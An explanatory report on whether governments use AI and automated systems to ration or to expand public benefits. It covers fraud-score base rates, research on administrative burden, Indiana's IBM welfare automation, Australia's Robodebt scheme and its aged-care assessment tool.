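# Will governments use AI to ration public services or to expand them?

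## Rationing, expansion and the two kinds of mistake

Government agencies decide who qualifies for cash, food, housing or medical care, and they make a great many of these decisions. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits to around 24.3 million people, according to *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), its yearly estimate of how much it pays wrongly. Agencies have used computers for parts of this work for decades. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out claims that look fraudulent, check who qualifies, rank people when there is not enough help for all, and sometimes find eligible people who have not claimed.

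Governments can use these tools to ration a service, by limiting who gets it or how much they get, or to expand it, by getting it to more of the people entitled to it or to people it did not reach before. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security*, a 2025 review of practice in mostly wealthy countries, found that social security agencies used AI mainly to answer clients' questions, automate office work and detect fraud. Few routinely used it to reach people who were missing out.

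### How an agency decides

A benefit decision runs through several steps, and an agency can lose people at each of them. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) describes the steps for older people in Pennsylvania applying for SNAP, the US food aid programme once known as food stamps. Applicants filed a claim covering everyone in the household, documented their identity, address, earnings, savings and expenses, and had an interview by phone or in person. The state usually had 30 days to decide. Recipients later went through recertification, in which they had to prove again that they qualified, for most older households every 36 months. In a survey from the late 1990s, the average application took about five hours, two trips and $10, though later rule changes have made applying somewhat easier.

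Two more steps follow the decision. In an audit, officials check whether the payments in a sample of cases were right. In an appeal, a claimant asks another official or a tribunal to reconsider the decision. To do this, the claimant must suspect a mistake and have the time to contest it.

Governments can ration services by rule, such as lowering an income limit; by refusal, turning down claims or cutting off payments; by queue, making people wait; or by paperwork, asking for so much that some people give up. A new income limit has to pass in public and a refusal leaves a record, but people who give up partway through a form leave almost no trace.

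The agency can make two kinds of mistake, whatever method it uses. Wrongful inclusion means paying someone who is not entitled, or paying someone too much. Wrongful exclusion means refusing, cutting off or never reaching someone who is entitled.

Agencies measure wrongful inclusion much better than wrongful exclusion. At DWP, a team samples claims, works out what each award should have been, and sorts the overpayments into fraud (evidence or suspicion of intent), claimant error (wrong information, no such suspicion) and official error (the government's own mistake). In the financial year ending in 2026, it estimated overpayments at 3.2% of spending, or £9.9 billion, of which fraud made up 2.2 percentage points. It estimated underpayments through official error at 0.4%, or £1.2 billion. The United States audits SNAP in a similar way and calls the result the payment error rate.

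A sample of claims leaves out eligible people who never claimed, and there are often many of them. Take-up is the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it. Health Affairs (2020) put it at roughly 30–80% for targeted US programmes, against almost 100% for Social Security, the near-universal pension. For SNAP in 2012, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo report 83% overall but 42% among older people.

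### Four kinds of tool

People use "AI" for at least four different technologies, and they fail in different ways.

Fixed rules are conditions that a person writes down and a computer applies, so the same facts always give the same answer. In Catalonia, a 2015 law requires energy companies to keep a basic supply running for poor households that stop paying. Checking whether a household qualified took five exchanges of data, three rounds of consent and a manual check. The OECD reports an estimate that this procedure kept out more than half of eligible households. A public consortium then built software that gathers the data, applies the legal conditions and fills in the report. The OECD classes this software as AI, although it does not learn from past cases.

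Data matching compares the records that different offices hold on the same person. According to the OECD, Estonia, Norway and the Slovak Republic use it to grant child benefit automatically when a baby is born. It can also find benefit recipients whose tax records show wages the agency didn't know about.

A machine-learned risk score is a number that a model trained on earlier cases gives a new case, to help staff choose which cases to look at. No person writes the scoring rule, so staff can't simply read it. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency ran such a model to select claims for investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, although random checks showed that women made no more mistakes than men. Among people who had made no mistakes, the model also flagged those with foreign backgrounds, below-median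 incomes or no degree more often than others.

Language models are trained on vast amounts of text and can read and write it. According to the OECD (2025), the US Department of Health and Human Services uses AI to summarise documents and draft text, which is typical language-model work. Not every chatbot uses a language model. The Canada Revenue Agency's existing chatbot could only match questions to stored answers, which makes it a fixed-rule tool.

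### What a 2% base rate does to a fraud score

The base rate is the share of an agency's cases that are of the kind it is looking for. Suppose an agency runs a fraud score over 100,000 cases, of which 2,000, or 2%, are fraudulent. Suppose the score is fairly good, flagging 80% of the fraudulent cases and only 10% of the honest ones. It then flags 1,600 fraudulent cases and 9,800 honest ones, so about 86% of the 11,400 flagged cases, or six in every seven, are honest. These are false positives, cases the tool flags that turn out not to be what it was looking for.

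Before a flag, the odds of fraud are 2 to 98. A flag multiplies those odds by the share of frauds flagged divided by the share of honest people flagged, which here is 80% over 10%, or 8. The odds become 16 to 98, a 14% chance of fraud. For a flag to be right half the time, the ratio would have to be 49, so the score could wrongly flag only about 1.6% of honest people while still catching 80% of frauds. A stricter cut-off helps only partly. If the score caught 40% of frauds and wrongly flagged 2% of honest people, 71% of those flagged would still be innocent, and it would miss 1,200 frauds.

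A likelihood ratio of 8 is higher than that of at least one well-known tool. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) uses a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. The paper is about predicting violence among criminal defendants, but the same arithmetic applies here. Where 17.3% of defendants went on to reoffend violently, 47% of flags were correct. At a 2% base rate, only 8% would be.

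Base rates differ widely between real benefits. DWP's 2.2% figure for fraud can't be used in this calculation because it is a share of money, not of cases. But the department also publishes the share of claims that it overpays for any reason, which is 2 in 100 for the State Pension and 21 in 100 for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. If the imaginary score were used to find overpayments, 14% of its flags would be correct for the State Pension and 68% for Universal Credit. An agency that tests a tool on one benefit and then uses it on another may therefore find that it works badly, even if the code is the same.

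At most agencies, a member of staff reviews the flag and makes or confirms the decision. Because six flags in seven are wrong, a reviewer who tends to trust the score will usually be mistaken. If the agency stops payments while it investigates, all 9,800 false positives become wrongful exclusions, at least for a time.

An agency can also use the same kind of score for outreach, which means contacting people who may be entitled to a benefit but have not claimed it. Suppose it scores 100,000 people who receive nothing, 2,000 of whom are entitled to a benefit, and sends a letter to everyone the score flags. The arithmetic is the same as before, so 1,600 letters go to entitled people and 9,800 go to people who do not qualify. At about $1 per person, which is what a mailing in Pennsylvania cost, the wasted letters cost less than $10,000. Someone who does not qualify may spend hours on an application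 that fails, but nobody is investigated or loses a payment.

In outreach, the harmful mistake is to miss someone who is entitled. The score overlooks 400 such people, who get no letter and stay excluded, whereas a miss in a fraud hunt costs the treasury some money. An agency doing outreach should therefore set a loose cut-off or skip the score, since writing to all 100,000 people would cost about $100,000. The OECD makes a similar point about software that predicts repeat domestic violence, saying that people will probably tolerate more false alarms if police use the prediction to decide which calls to answer first than if it leads to something more severe.

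It also matters who bears the harm of false accusations. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a firm that audits applicants who may be gaming its tests. The audits sometimes flag honest people. If the firm bears none of that harm, it does best by auditing little and punishing severely. A planner who counts the harm audits more and punishes less. A benefits agency has much the same incentive as the firm if accusing honest claimants doesn't hurt its budget.

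### Why hassle rations

Researchers use the term "administrative burden" for the time, effort, knowledge and stress it takes to claim and keep a benefit. In *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, Herd and Moynihan (2025) divide it into learning costs (finding out that a programme exists and what it requires), compliance costs (forms and documents) and psychological costs (the emotional toll of dealing with officials). They warn that people with the greatest needs may struggle most to overcome these burdens.

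Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, make a serious argument on the other side, that making a benefit unpleasant to get may help direct it to those who need it most. A government cannot see need directly, only indicators such as income, which people can hide or adjust. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a payment and another only 10. An "ordeal" that takes 11 units of well-being from anyone who claims the payment leaves the first person with a gain of 89 and deters the second. The ordeal itself is pure waste, but the government spends less on people who hardly need the money and can afford to give more to those who do.

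Nichols and Zeckhauser say the argument holds only if the restriction burdens the people the programme wants to keep out substantially more than the people it wants to help. If illness or the lack of a car makes the burden of the same form 120 units for the needier person and 5 for the other, the form keeps out the wrong person. Their own example shows how this can happen. Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, would pay for a little girl with viral encephalitis only if she stayed in hospital, and she preferred to be at home. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser agreed with the exception but thought the rule might still be efficient on average, because most very sick people would choose the hospital anyway.

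In 2016, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo ran a large experiment to test which way the sorting runs. Pennsylvania gave Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit that helps people claim benefits, a list of residents aged 60 and over who were on Medicaid but not SNAP and therefore probably qualified for SNAP. The list came from data matching, with no risk score. The researchers randomly assigned 31,888 people to three equal groups. One group heard nothing. Another got a letter from the state saying that they might qualify, with a state number to call, and in most cases a reminder postcard eight weeks later. The third got nearly identical mail with the non-profit's number, where staff filled in the application over the phone and helped with the documents. People in this group who went on to apply spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with the staff.

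| Group | Enrolled within nine months | Average monthly benefit of those who enrolled | Outreach cost per extra person enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 6% | $146 | none |
| Letter | 11% | $115 | about $20 |
| Letter and help | 18% | $101 | about $60 |

About 30% of people called in each group that got letters, so the gap between 11% and 18% comes from the help. About 45% of callers enrolled with help and 23% without it. The state approved about three-quarters of applications in every group, which suggests that help worked mainly by getting people to apply at all. Dropping the postcard, which cost about 35 cents, cut the response by a fifth. Nearly all of the extra enrolment remained 23 months later.

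SNAP pays less to people with more income, so the falling averages in the benefit column mean that the letters and the phone help brought in people who were better off than those who enrolled unprompted. They were also healthier and more likely to be white and to speak English as their first language. Up to a point, then, the hassle had been screening out people with less need, as Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument predicts.

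But the 70% who never called looked needier than those who did. Their health care had cost an average of $13,656 the year before, compared with $7,316 for callers, and the researchers predicted higher food benefits for them. Opening an official letter and phoning a stranger is also an ordeal, and it seems to have stopped many of the people SNAP most wants to reach. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also found signs that people, especially needier ones, underestimate what they would gain by applying. They calculate that the outreach would have benefited society substantially more if it had reached needier people.

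The new enrollees were "better off" only in a relative sense. Everyone in the experiment was on Medicaid, and the new enrollees received about $1,300 a year in food aid on average. In theory the ordeal deters impostors, but in Pennsylvania it deterred people who were legally entitled to the aid, which is wrongful exclusion even if others needed it more. The result may not hold everywhere, because only about a fifth of low-income older Americans without SNAP are on Medicaid.

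Later studies have mostly found that more people claim benefits when claiming is made easier. In another randomised experiment, *Helping low-income families access WIC and free early childhood education*, Valant and Weixler (2026) offered SNAP applicants information or application support for other programmes. This led to large increases in applications to WIC, which provides food to pregnant women, new mothers and small children. In *Burden Reduction in a Social Safety Net Program Reduces Mortality*, Saunders, Herd and colleagues (2025) studied Supplemental Security Income, a US cash benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. They found that reducing the burden of claiming increased access, and they estimate that the risk of death was about 39% lower among those who enrolled. If that estimate is roughly right, the paperwork had been keeping out people who badly needed the money.

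## Indiana: automated eligibility checks from 2007 to 2009

Between 2007 and 2009 Indiana introduced call centres, online forms and scanned documents to replace much of the face-to-face claims process for SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a small cash benefit for poor families with children. The new process reached about two-thirds of the state's counties, and enrolment there fell well below what it would otherwise have been. This is one of the best-measured cases of rationing by paperwork, though the state had presented the change partly as a way to widen access.

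### The contract

Mitch Daniels, who won the governorship in November 2004, said he had inherited "America's worst welfare system" and complained of errors, fraud and poor service. Some officials also thought that close ties between caseworkers and clients invited fraud, and in one case a caseworker had colluded with members of an Indianapolis church congregation to take $62,000. However, *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that Indiana's SNAP error rates in 2007 were only slightly above the national average and below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

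On 27 December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion agreement with IBM, which led a group of companies that included Affiliated Computer Services. (The Nation says Daniels announced a value of $1.16 billion that November.) The Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed, lists lower administrative costs among the agreement's aims but gives no figure for the savings. Other aims were to fight fraud, move more people from welfare into work, and expand access while "decreasing inconvenience". Inconvenience was a real problem. According to the Court of Appeals of Indiana's *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp* (2014), analysts had found that clients were making more than two million unnecessary trips a year.

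Before the change, each local caseworker had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the whole application. After it, people applied online or by phone, sent in their documents for scanning, and had an interview with a call-centre worker. A computer put each task in a queue, so clients spoke to a different person on every call. About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. State officials still made the final decision on who qualified.

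Indiana's programme automated processes without using machine learning or risk scores. The state also got less automation than it had paid for. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the programme never reached the expected level of automation and fell back on caseworkers.

### How an entitled person lost benefits

An application or recertification could require as many as 20 to 30 documents, including bank statements, identity cards and utility bills, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group whose Indiana branch sued the state. If one was missing, the agency rejected the claim. IBM's system was paperless, so clients also had to resend any documents the state held only on paper, and some could not find them in time. Even clients who sent everything could have a document missing. Wu and Meyer, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, report about 11,000 unprocessed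 documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost documents by early 2009.

The phone system also failed. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered, while clients who missed the agency's call for an interview could lose their claim. *Data Justice Stories* (2022), a collection of case studies, notes that some people missed theirs because they had run out of call minutes. In its later complaint against IBM, the state described a woman who missed her recertification interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She phoned the call centre to explain, but still lost Medicaid and then SNAP.

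Staff often assumed that a mistake was the client's fault and treated it as a refusal to cooperate. The client then got a letter giving "failure to cooperate" as the reason, without saying which document or step was the problem. Clients who couldn't tell what was missing could only apply again or appeal, and either could take months.

The contract gave the companies a reason to close cases quickly. It set penalties for both late and inaccurate work, but the accuracy penalties were to start only once the system covered the whole state, which never happened. IBM did pay damages for missing timeliness targets. Denying a case removed it from the queue just as approving it did, and Eubanks reports that workers who had fallen far behind sometimes recommended premature denials to make their work look more timely.

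Sheila Perdue had received benefits for several years when the agency told her to recertify by phone. According to the ACLU of Indiana, which represented her, nerve damage to both ears kept her from hearing much of what the interviewer said. She asked for a meeting in person, but the agency refused. She then took every document she could think of to a local help centre and asked staff to check that nothing was missing, but they also refused. Months later she received a notice ending her benefits for "failure to cooperate".

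Her class action reached the Indiana Supreme Court in 2012 and partly succeeded. In the opinion, excerpted in Case Clips' *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the court held that the notices violated the constitutional right to due process because applicants must be able to learn the precise reason for a refusal. It also held that the agency had to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, though not necessarily by giving them a caseworker. But the court found that federal law lets the agency refuse food aid to people who fail to cooperate, so Indiana could keep refusing SNAP on that ground if it properly explained its refusals.

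### What happened to enrolment

The state switched only some counties to the new process, so Wu and Meyer could estimate how many people it removed, which stories like Perdue's cannot show. Twelve counties switched in October 2007, 27 in March 2008 and 20 in May 2008. The other 33 of Indiana's 92 counties never did. The researchers linked administrative records on nearly 3 million recipients to federal tax data.

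The counties that switched were poorer and more rural than the rest, so comparing enrolment levels would be misleading. Wu and Meyer instead compared changes in enrolment, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose SNAP enrolment grew by 20% in the counties that kept the old process and by 2% in those that switched. Without the switch, enrolment in the second group would presumably have grown by 20% too, so it is 15% lower than it would have been (1.02 divided by 1.20 is 0.85). The method works only if enrolment in the two groups would have moved together without the switch. SNAP enrolment in both groups had followed nearly parallel paths for about 18 years beforehand.

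| Programme | Usual time between recertifications | Enrolment one year after the switch | Enrolment four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months | 24% lower | no gap |
| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | 3% lower (not statistically significant) |
| Medicaid | 12 months | 4% lower | 2% lower |

About 251,000 people in the counties that switched were on SNAP in September 2007, so 15% of them would be about 38,000. TANF enrolment kept falling and was 27% lower after two years. It later recovered fully, probably because families can stay on TANF only for a limited time, so most of those enrolled in 2007 would have left within a few years anyway.

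The recession that began as the system spread and the floods of 2008 could have distorted these results. But unemployment followed similar trends in both groups of counties, and leaving out the 26 counties with the worst flooding changed little. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, barely moved. The Medicaid estimate is the least certain, because it stops being statistically significant when the researchers allow for neighbouring counties having switched together.

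TANF lost many more people than Medicaid mostly because its recipients have to deal with the agency far more often. They recertify every six months and must report every change in income, and each extra check gave the new system another chance to drop someone. TANF recipients are also poorer and might cope worse with forms, so Wu and Meyer followed only people who had been on all three programmes in September 2007. Over three years, the switch cut this group's TANF enrolment by about 10%, its SNAP enrolment by 4.5% and its Medicaid enrolment by a statistically insignificant 0.5%. These were the same people, so differences in how well recipients cope with forms can't explain most of the gap.

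### Who left

The effects differed between applicants and existing recipients. In the counties that switched, average incomes among new SNAP recipients were about 9% lower than they would otherwise have been, and disability was more common. The hassle had deterred better-off applicants, as Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory predicts and as Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found in Pennsylvania.

The screening worked badly among people already receiving benefits. People who left SNAP in the switching counties had incomes about 8% lower than leavers would have had without the switch. They were also more often disabled and had been receiving larger benefits. Wu and Meyer's explanation is that burdens push out both the least and the most needy. The least needy are mostly found among applicants, while people recertifying are more likely to depend on the benefit.

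The average leaver was still better off than the average person who stayed. Before the switch, leavers had a mean 2007 income of $24,540, adjusted to a family of two adults and two children, against $14,900 for all recipients, and an 8% drop does not close that gap. But most leavers would have left under the old system too. About 5.9% of recipients left each month before the switch, and the new system added roughly 0.74 percentage points, so it caused about one exit in nine. If the incomes of the other eight leavers were unchanged, the ninth would need an income of about $7,000 to lower the average by 8%. The true figure is probably higher, because recent joiners were also poorer and some of them soon left. Still, the people the new system pushed out were quite possibly needier than those who stayed.

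Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied a much smaller burden, a later date for the SNAP recertification interview. They found that the people who lost benefits because of it were as needy as the average participant. Most soon returned to the program, but a quarter stayed off it for more than a year.

Not all of the enrolment losses were wrongful exclusions, since some of the missing people no longer qualified or never had. Audits suggest this too. The share of SNAP cases receiving too much fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 relative to the country as a whole, though the audit data cannot separate the counties that switched from those that did not. Wu and Meyer accept that a burdensome process can be worthwhile if it keeps out many ineligible people and few eligible ones. They doubt that Indiana's met that test, because the additional eligible people it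 refused were mainly the needier ones. Higher-poverty counties also lost a larger share of their recipients.

### Cancellation and the courts

Problems appeared as soon as the first twelve counties switched, but the state went ahead with the next two waves. In May 2008 the head of the agency told legislators that it was serving more people, faster, than ever before. That December Daniels called the new system "far better than what preceded it". The state also enlarged IBM's job eleven times. One addition was the Healthy Indiana Plan, health insurance for uninsured people on low incomes. Far more people applied than the state had expected, which put IBM further behind and slowed access to other services.

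The state halted the rollout in January 2009 and in March sent IBM a list of 36 problems. Federal Medicaid officials then wrote that they had received numerous complaints, including reports of people wrongly losing coverage, and that Indiana was breaking federal rules. In October the state gave IBM notice that the contract would end in December. It moved to a "hybrid" system that put eligibility decisions back in local offices and gave clients more contact with staff.

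By then IBM had received $437 million. In May 2010 the state and IBM sued each other for breach of contract. IBM argued that the state's design had been bound to fail, and it also pointed to the recession and the floods. In 2012 the trial judge largely sided with IBM, finding no material breach (a failure serious enough to justify ending the contract), and awarded it about $62.7 million in all. The Court of Appeals of Indiana reversed the main finding in 2014. It said IBM had failed at the most basic part of the job, getting help to poor people on time.

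The Indiana Supreme Court agreed in 2016 that the breach was material, though it relied on the contract's own performance standards. IBM's executives had conceded that the state had reason to be dissatisfied. IBM had never used the contract's procedures for adjusting to a recession or a flood, so it could not cite either as an excuse.

In 2017 a trial judge awarded the state $128 million in damages and subtracted about $50 million that the state owed IBM for equipment, subcontracts and extra work, which left IBM owing $78.2 million. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the damages in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019). Nearly all of the $128 million was for the state's added cost of moving to the hybrid system. One justice dissented on this point, arguing that IBM had never agreed to provide the more expensive system. He warned that vendors would now avoid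 the state or charge it more to cover the risk.

### What carries over to AI

Indiana is poor evidence about machine learning. Its system had no risk score, so the case can't show whether one would flag honest people or treat some groups worse than others. It also doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because the counties lost their caseworkers, gained a private contractor, moved to phone interviews and discarded their paper files all at once. Wu and Meyer measured the combined effect of these changes. Far fewer people might have lost benefits if the call centre had been well staffed.

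The lesson about incomplete cases still applies to AI. Indiana treated a missing document or a missed call as the client's failure, and with too few staff, that rule led to thousands of closures. Software that reads documents and answers phones could remove the staff shortage. But if the agency kept the rule, the same software could also close cases faster, including those of people who can't use a phone or find a bank statement.

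Many of the conditions that led to Indiana's losses are now common. By 2016 every US state offered online applications, call centres or telephone interviews for SNAP, up from ten in 2002. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes call centres as one of the main ways people still deal with the programme, and discusses a court case that showed a state's call centre and understaffed local offices were overwhelmed.

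## Australia: automated debt notices and computer-scored care

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, people who couldn't produce an old payslip could end up owing the government money, whereas people in Indiana who couldn't produce a document lost their benefits. Robodebt used data matching and simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. Since November 2025, Australia has used another rule-based program to set how much home care older people get, and the assessor who interviews them cannot change its result.

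### How averaging created debts

Centrelink, the federal agency that pays Australian benefits, calculates unemployment benefit for each fortnight separately. Claimants report what they earned in each fortnight, and the payment falls as earnings rise. The tax office's records gave a person's pay from each employer as a yearly total. To compare the two, Robodebt spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

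Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. Her tax record shows A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit, when she earned nothing. Suppose also, simplifying the real rules, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

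| In each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit | A$550 | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment is A$5,850. She owes nothing and reported everything correctly.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it fails for people who move in and out of work, the main group unemployment benefit is meant for. The error can also go the other way. Under the same imaginary rules, a woman who stays on benefit all year and earns A$200 every second fortnight would seem slightly underpaid, because her average of A$100 a fortnight is too low to reduce her benefit. The government, however, had set up the scheme to find overpayments.

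### How silence became proof

A gap between someone's tax record and the income they reported is a fair reason to look at the case. Before Robodebt, staff investigated such gaps by asking employers for payroll details, and did about 20,000 of these checks a year. At its height, the automated system started about 20,000 a week.

Centrelink left the checking to recipients, sending each a letter that asked them to confirm or correct their income online. The yearly figure was often right, so a careful person might well confirm it without realising that the software would then average it. To avoid this, people had to enter their pay for each fortnight and support it with payslips or bank statements, for years going back to 2010–11. If someone didn't reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the software averaged their income anyway.

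Robodebt largely removed the usual staff review, and people flagged by mistake had to prove the error. The law required the government to show that a debt existed, but a person's average income does not show what they earned in a particular fortnight.

### The savings came before the legal check

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging, as the government used it, produced inaccurate results and broke the law. The Department of Human Services, which then ran Centrelink, devised the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a savings measure in the 2015 budget. The government expected the scheme and related measures to save at least A$1.5 billion, and it expanded the scheme in later budgets.

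Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the cabinet proposal stated that no change in the law was needed. Once the savings were in the budget, any minister or official who stopped the scheme would have had to explain the shortfall. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, whose preface appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), described how far public servants went to oblige ministers on a "quest for savings". She also found dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

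The government had plenty of chances to stop using income averaging. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly rejected the method. The department did not take these decisions to the tribunal's higher level, where a ruling would have been public. In 2018 an outside law firm told the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, and the department never had the draft finalised. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, its top legal adviser, also advised that the method was unlawful.

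### Debts, refunds and settlements

According to the Federal Court in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the commissioner as writing that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

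Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for a debt of more than A$14,000, led a class action against the scheme, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The government settled in November 2020. It agreed to repay the A$751 million and pay A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* adds that the A$112 million included legal costs and that the government also agreed not to pursue certain invalid debts.

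Claimants used the Royal Commission's evidence to appeal against the first settlement in September 2024. A year later, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* announced a further A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives a total of A$548.5 million, which also covers A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the payments, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. Most of those who chose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027, but individually assessed payments will not start until mid-2028.

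About 125,000 people registered for compensation, so the average payment will be about A$3,800. Compensation also has a take-up problem. People had to register to be paid, and the number who did is less than a third of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts, though some of them may not have been eligible.

The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is well above the savings in the first budget, but the two sums aren't directly comparable. The settlements and their costs add up to less than A$700 million, so most of the A$2.4 billion must be debts that the government refunded or cancelled.

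### Caution about machine learning

Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, has moved slowly on machine learning. Senators questioned the agency about its trials soon after Information Age reported on them in *Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts* (2025). The agency's chief executive, David Hazlehurst, replied that it was "a long, long way" from putting such tools into use, according to Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots*.

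One pilot predicted which claims for disaster relief might be fraudulent, and staff checked those claims by hand before paying. Another model searched possible debts for cases where the person probably owed nothing, which could spare some people the kind of letter Robodebt sent. iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use* describes a further trial that looked for identity thieves trying to redirect someone's payments, so a correct flag protects the claimant. An earlier tool, built in 2014 and since dropped, searched ten years of records for the demographic traits of people Centrelink had overpaid.

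The agency has stated that it does not use AI to process claims and has no current plans to let AI decide who is entitled to a payment. But the Australian systems found to be unlawful have mostly used ordinary automation rather than AI. According to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that automated processes had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments. According to the title of the Ombudsman's report, this happened because the computer system was not updated after the law changed. A promise to keep AI out of benefit decisions would not have prevented these cancellations or Robodebt.

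### Computer-scored home care

Australia's Support at Home programme, which pays for nursing, cleaning and other help for older people in their own homes, began in November 2025. Applicants answer questions from an assessor, who enters the answers into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm places the applicant in one of eight funding levels, and another assigns a priority category.

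The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says the IAT is not AI, according to HelloCare (2025), a news site about aged care. The tool applies fixed rules based on experts' estimates of how much support people would need, given their answers, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. Open Forum warns that errors compound across the eleven established tests the IAT combines. If each test were right 95% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, all eleven would be right for 57% of people. Many of those mistakes would be too small to change anyone's funding level, but no one has published a study of how well the combined result predicts the care people go on to need.

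HelloCare reports that official guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust the tool's results, and the software included buttons for doing so. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of emails released under freedom of information law, shows officials preparing "dot points on override" in mid-October 2025, about two weeks before the launch. Assessors could no longer override results when the programme began.

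The government defends this on grounds of fairness and a limited budget. The department argues that standard rules distribute funding consistently, so two people with the same needs get the same help whoever assesses them. The argument has some merit because assessors who meet frail people in their homes would probably raise funding more often than they lowered it, and with a fixed budget each increase could mean a longer wait for someone else. But if assessors could override results and record why, the department would also learn where its rules fail, and it has no other routine way to find out.

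### Complaints, reviews and the government's reply

The Ombudsman reported on the IAT on 26 October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the main findings. He concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and called the tool a "technological black box". The tool also fell short of two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations. One was that people should be able to seek a review, read a plain-language explanation and see the rules behind an automated decision. The other was that a separate body should monitor and audit such decisions.

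But the Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct. The best available figures on how often they were wrong come from reviews of individual decisions. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on.

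That rate is high, but it can't be applied to everyone. People who think a result is badly wrong are the most likely to ask for a review, and there were only a few hundred requests, compared with more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25. On the other hand, mistakes were hard to spot because the department did not publish information about the funding algorithm until 6 October 2026, eleven months after launch. The law does not let anyone replace the tool's result with their own judgement, so a successful review presumably has to find an error in the answers entered into the tool.

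*End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a petition on Change.org, describes the petitioner's partner, who has a brain tumour and was on level 3 of 4 under the old system. Reassessment put the partner on level 3 of 8, with a fraction of the support, and the couple expected to give up physiotherapy. A campaigner's account of one case can't show how common such cuts are, but it does show the kind of judgement at stake, because a clinician who thought the physiotherapy was keeping the patient mobile would have had no power to restore it.

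Critics also blame the tool for delays, but the evidence for this is weaker. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's interim report that November linked flawed scoring to severe delays and to early moves into hospital or residential care. In its *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care, the system's watchdog, lists flaws in the tool alongside long waits, higher prices and client fees. Long waits came before the tool, so Australia was already rationing home care by queue when the tool added rationing by score. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

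In reply to the Ombudsman, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to revise the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. The trials had also tested only the questions. According to Aged Care Guide, senators learned at a hearing that no one had trialled the algorithm, which turns the answers into funding, before its launch.

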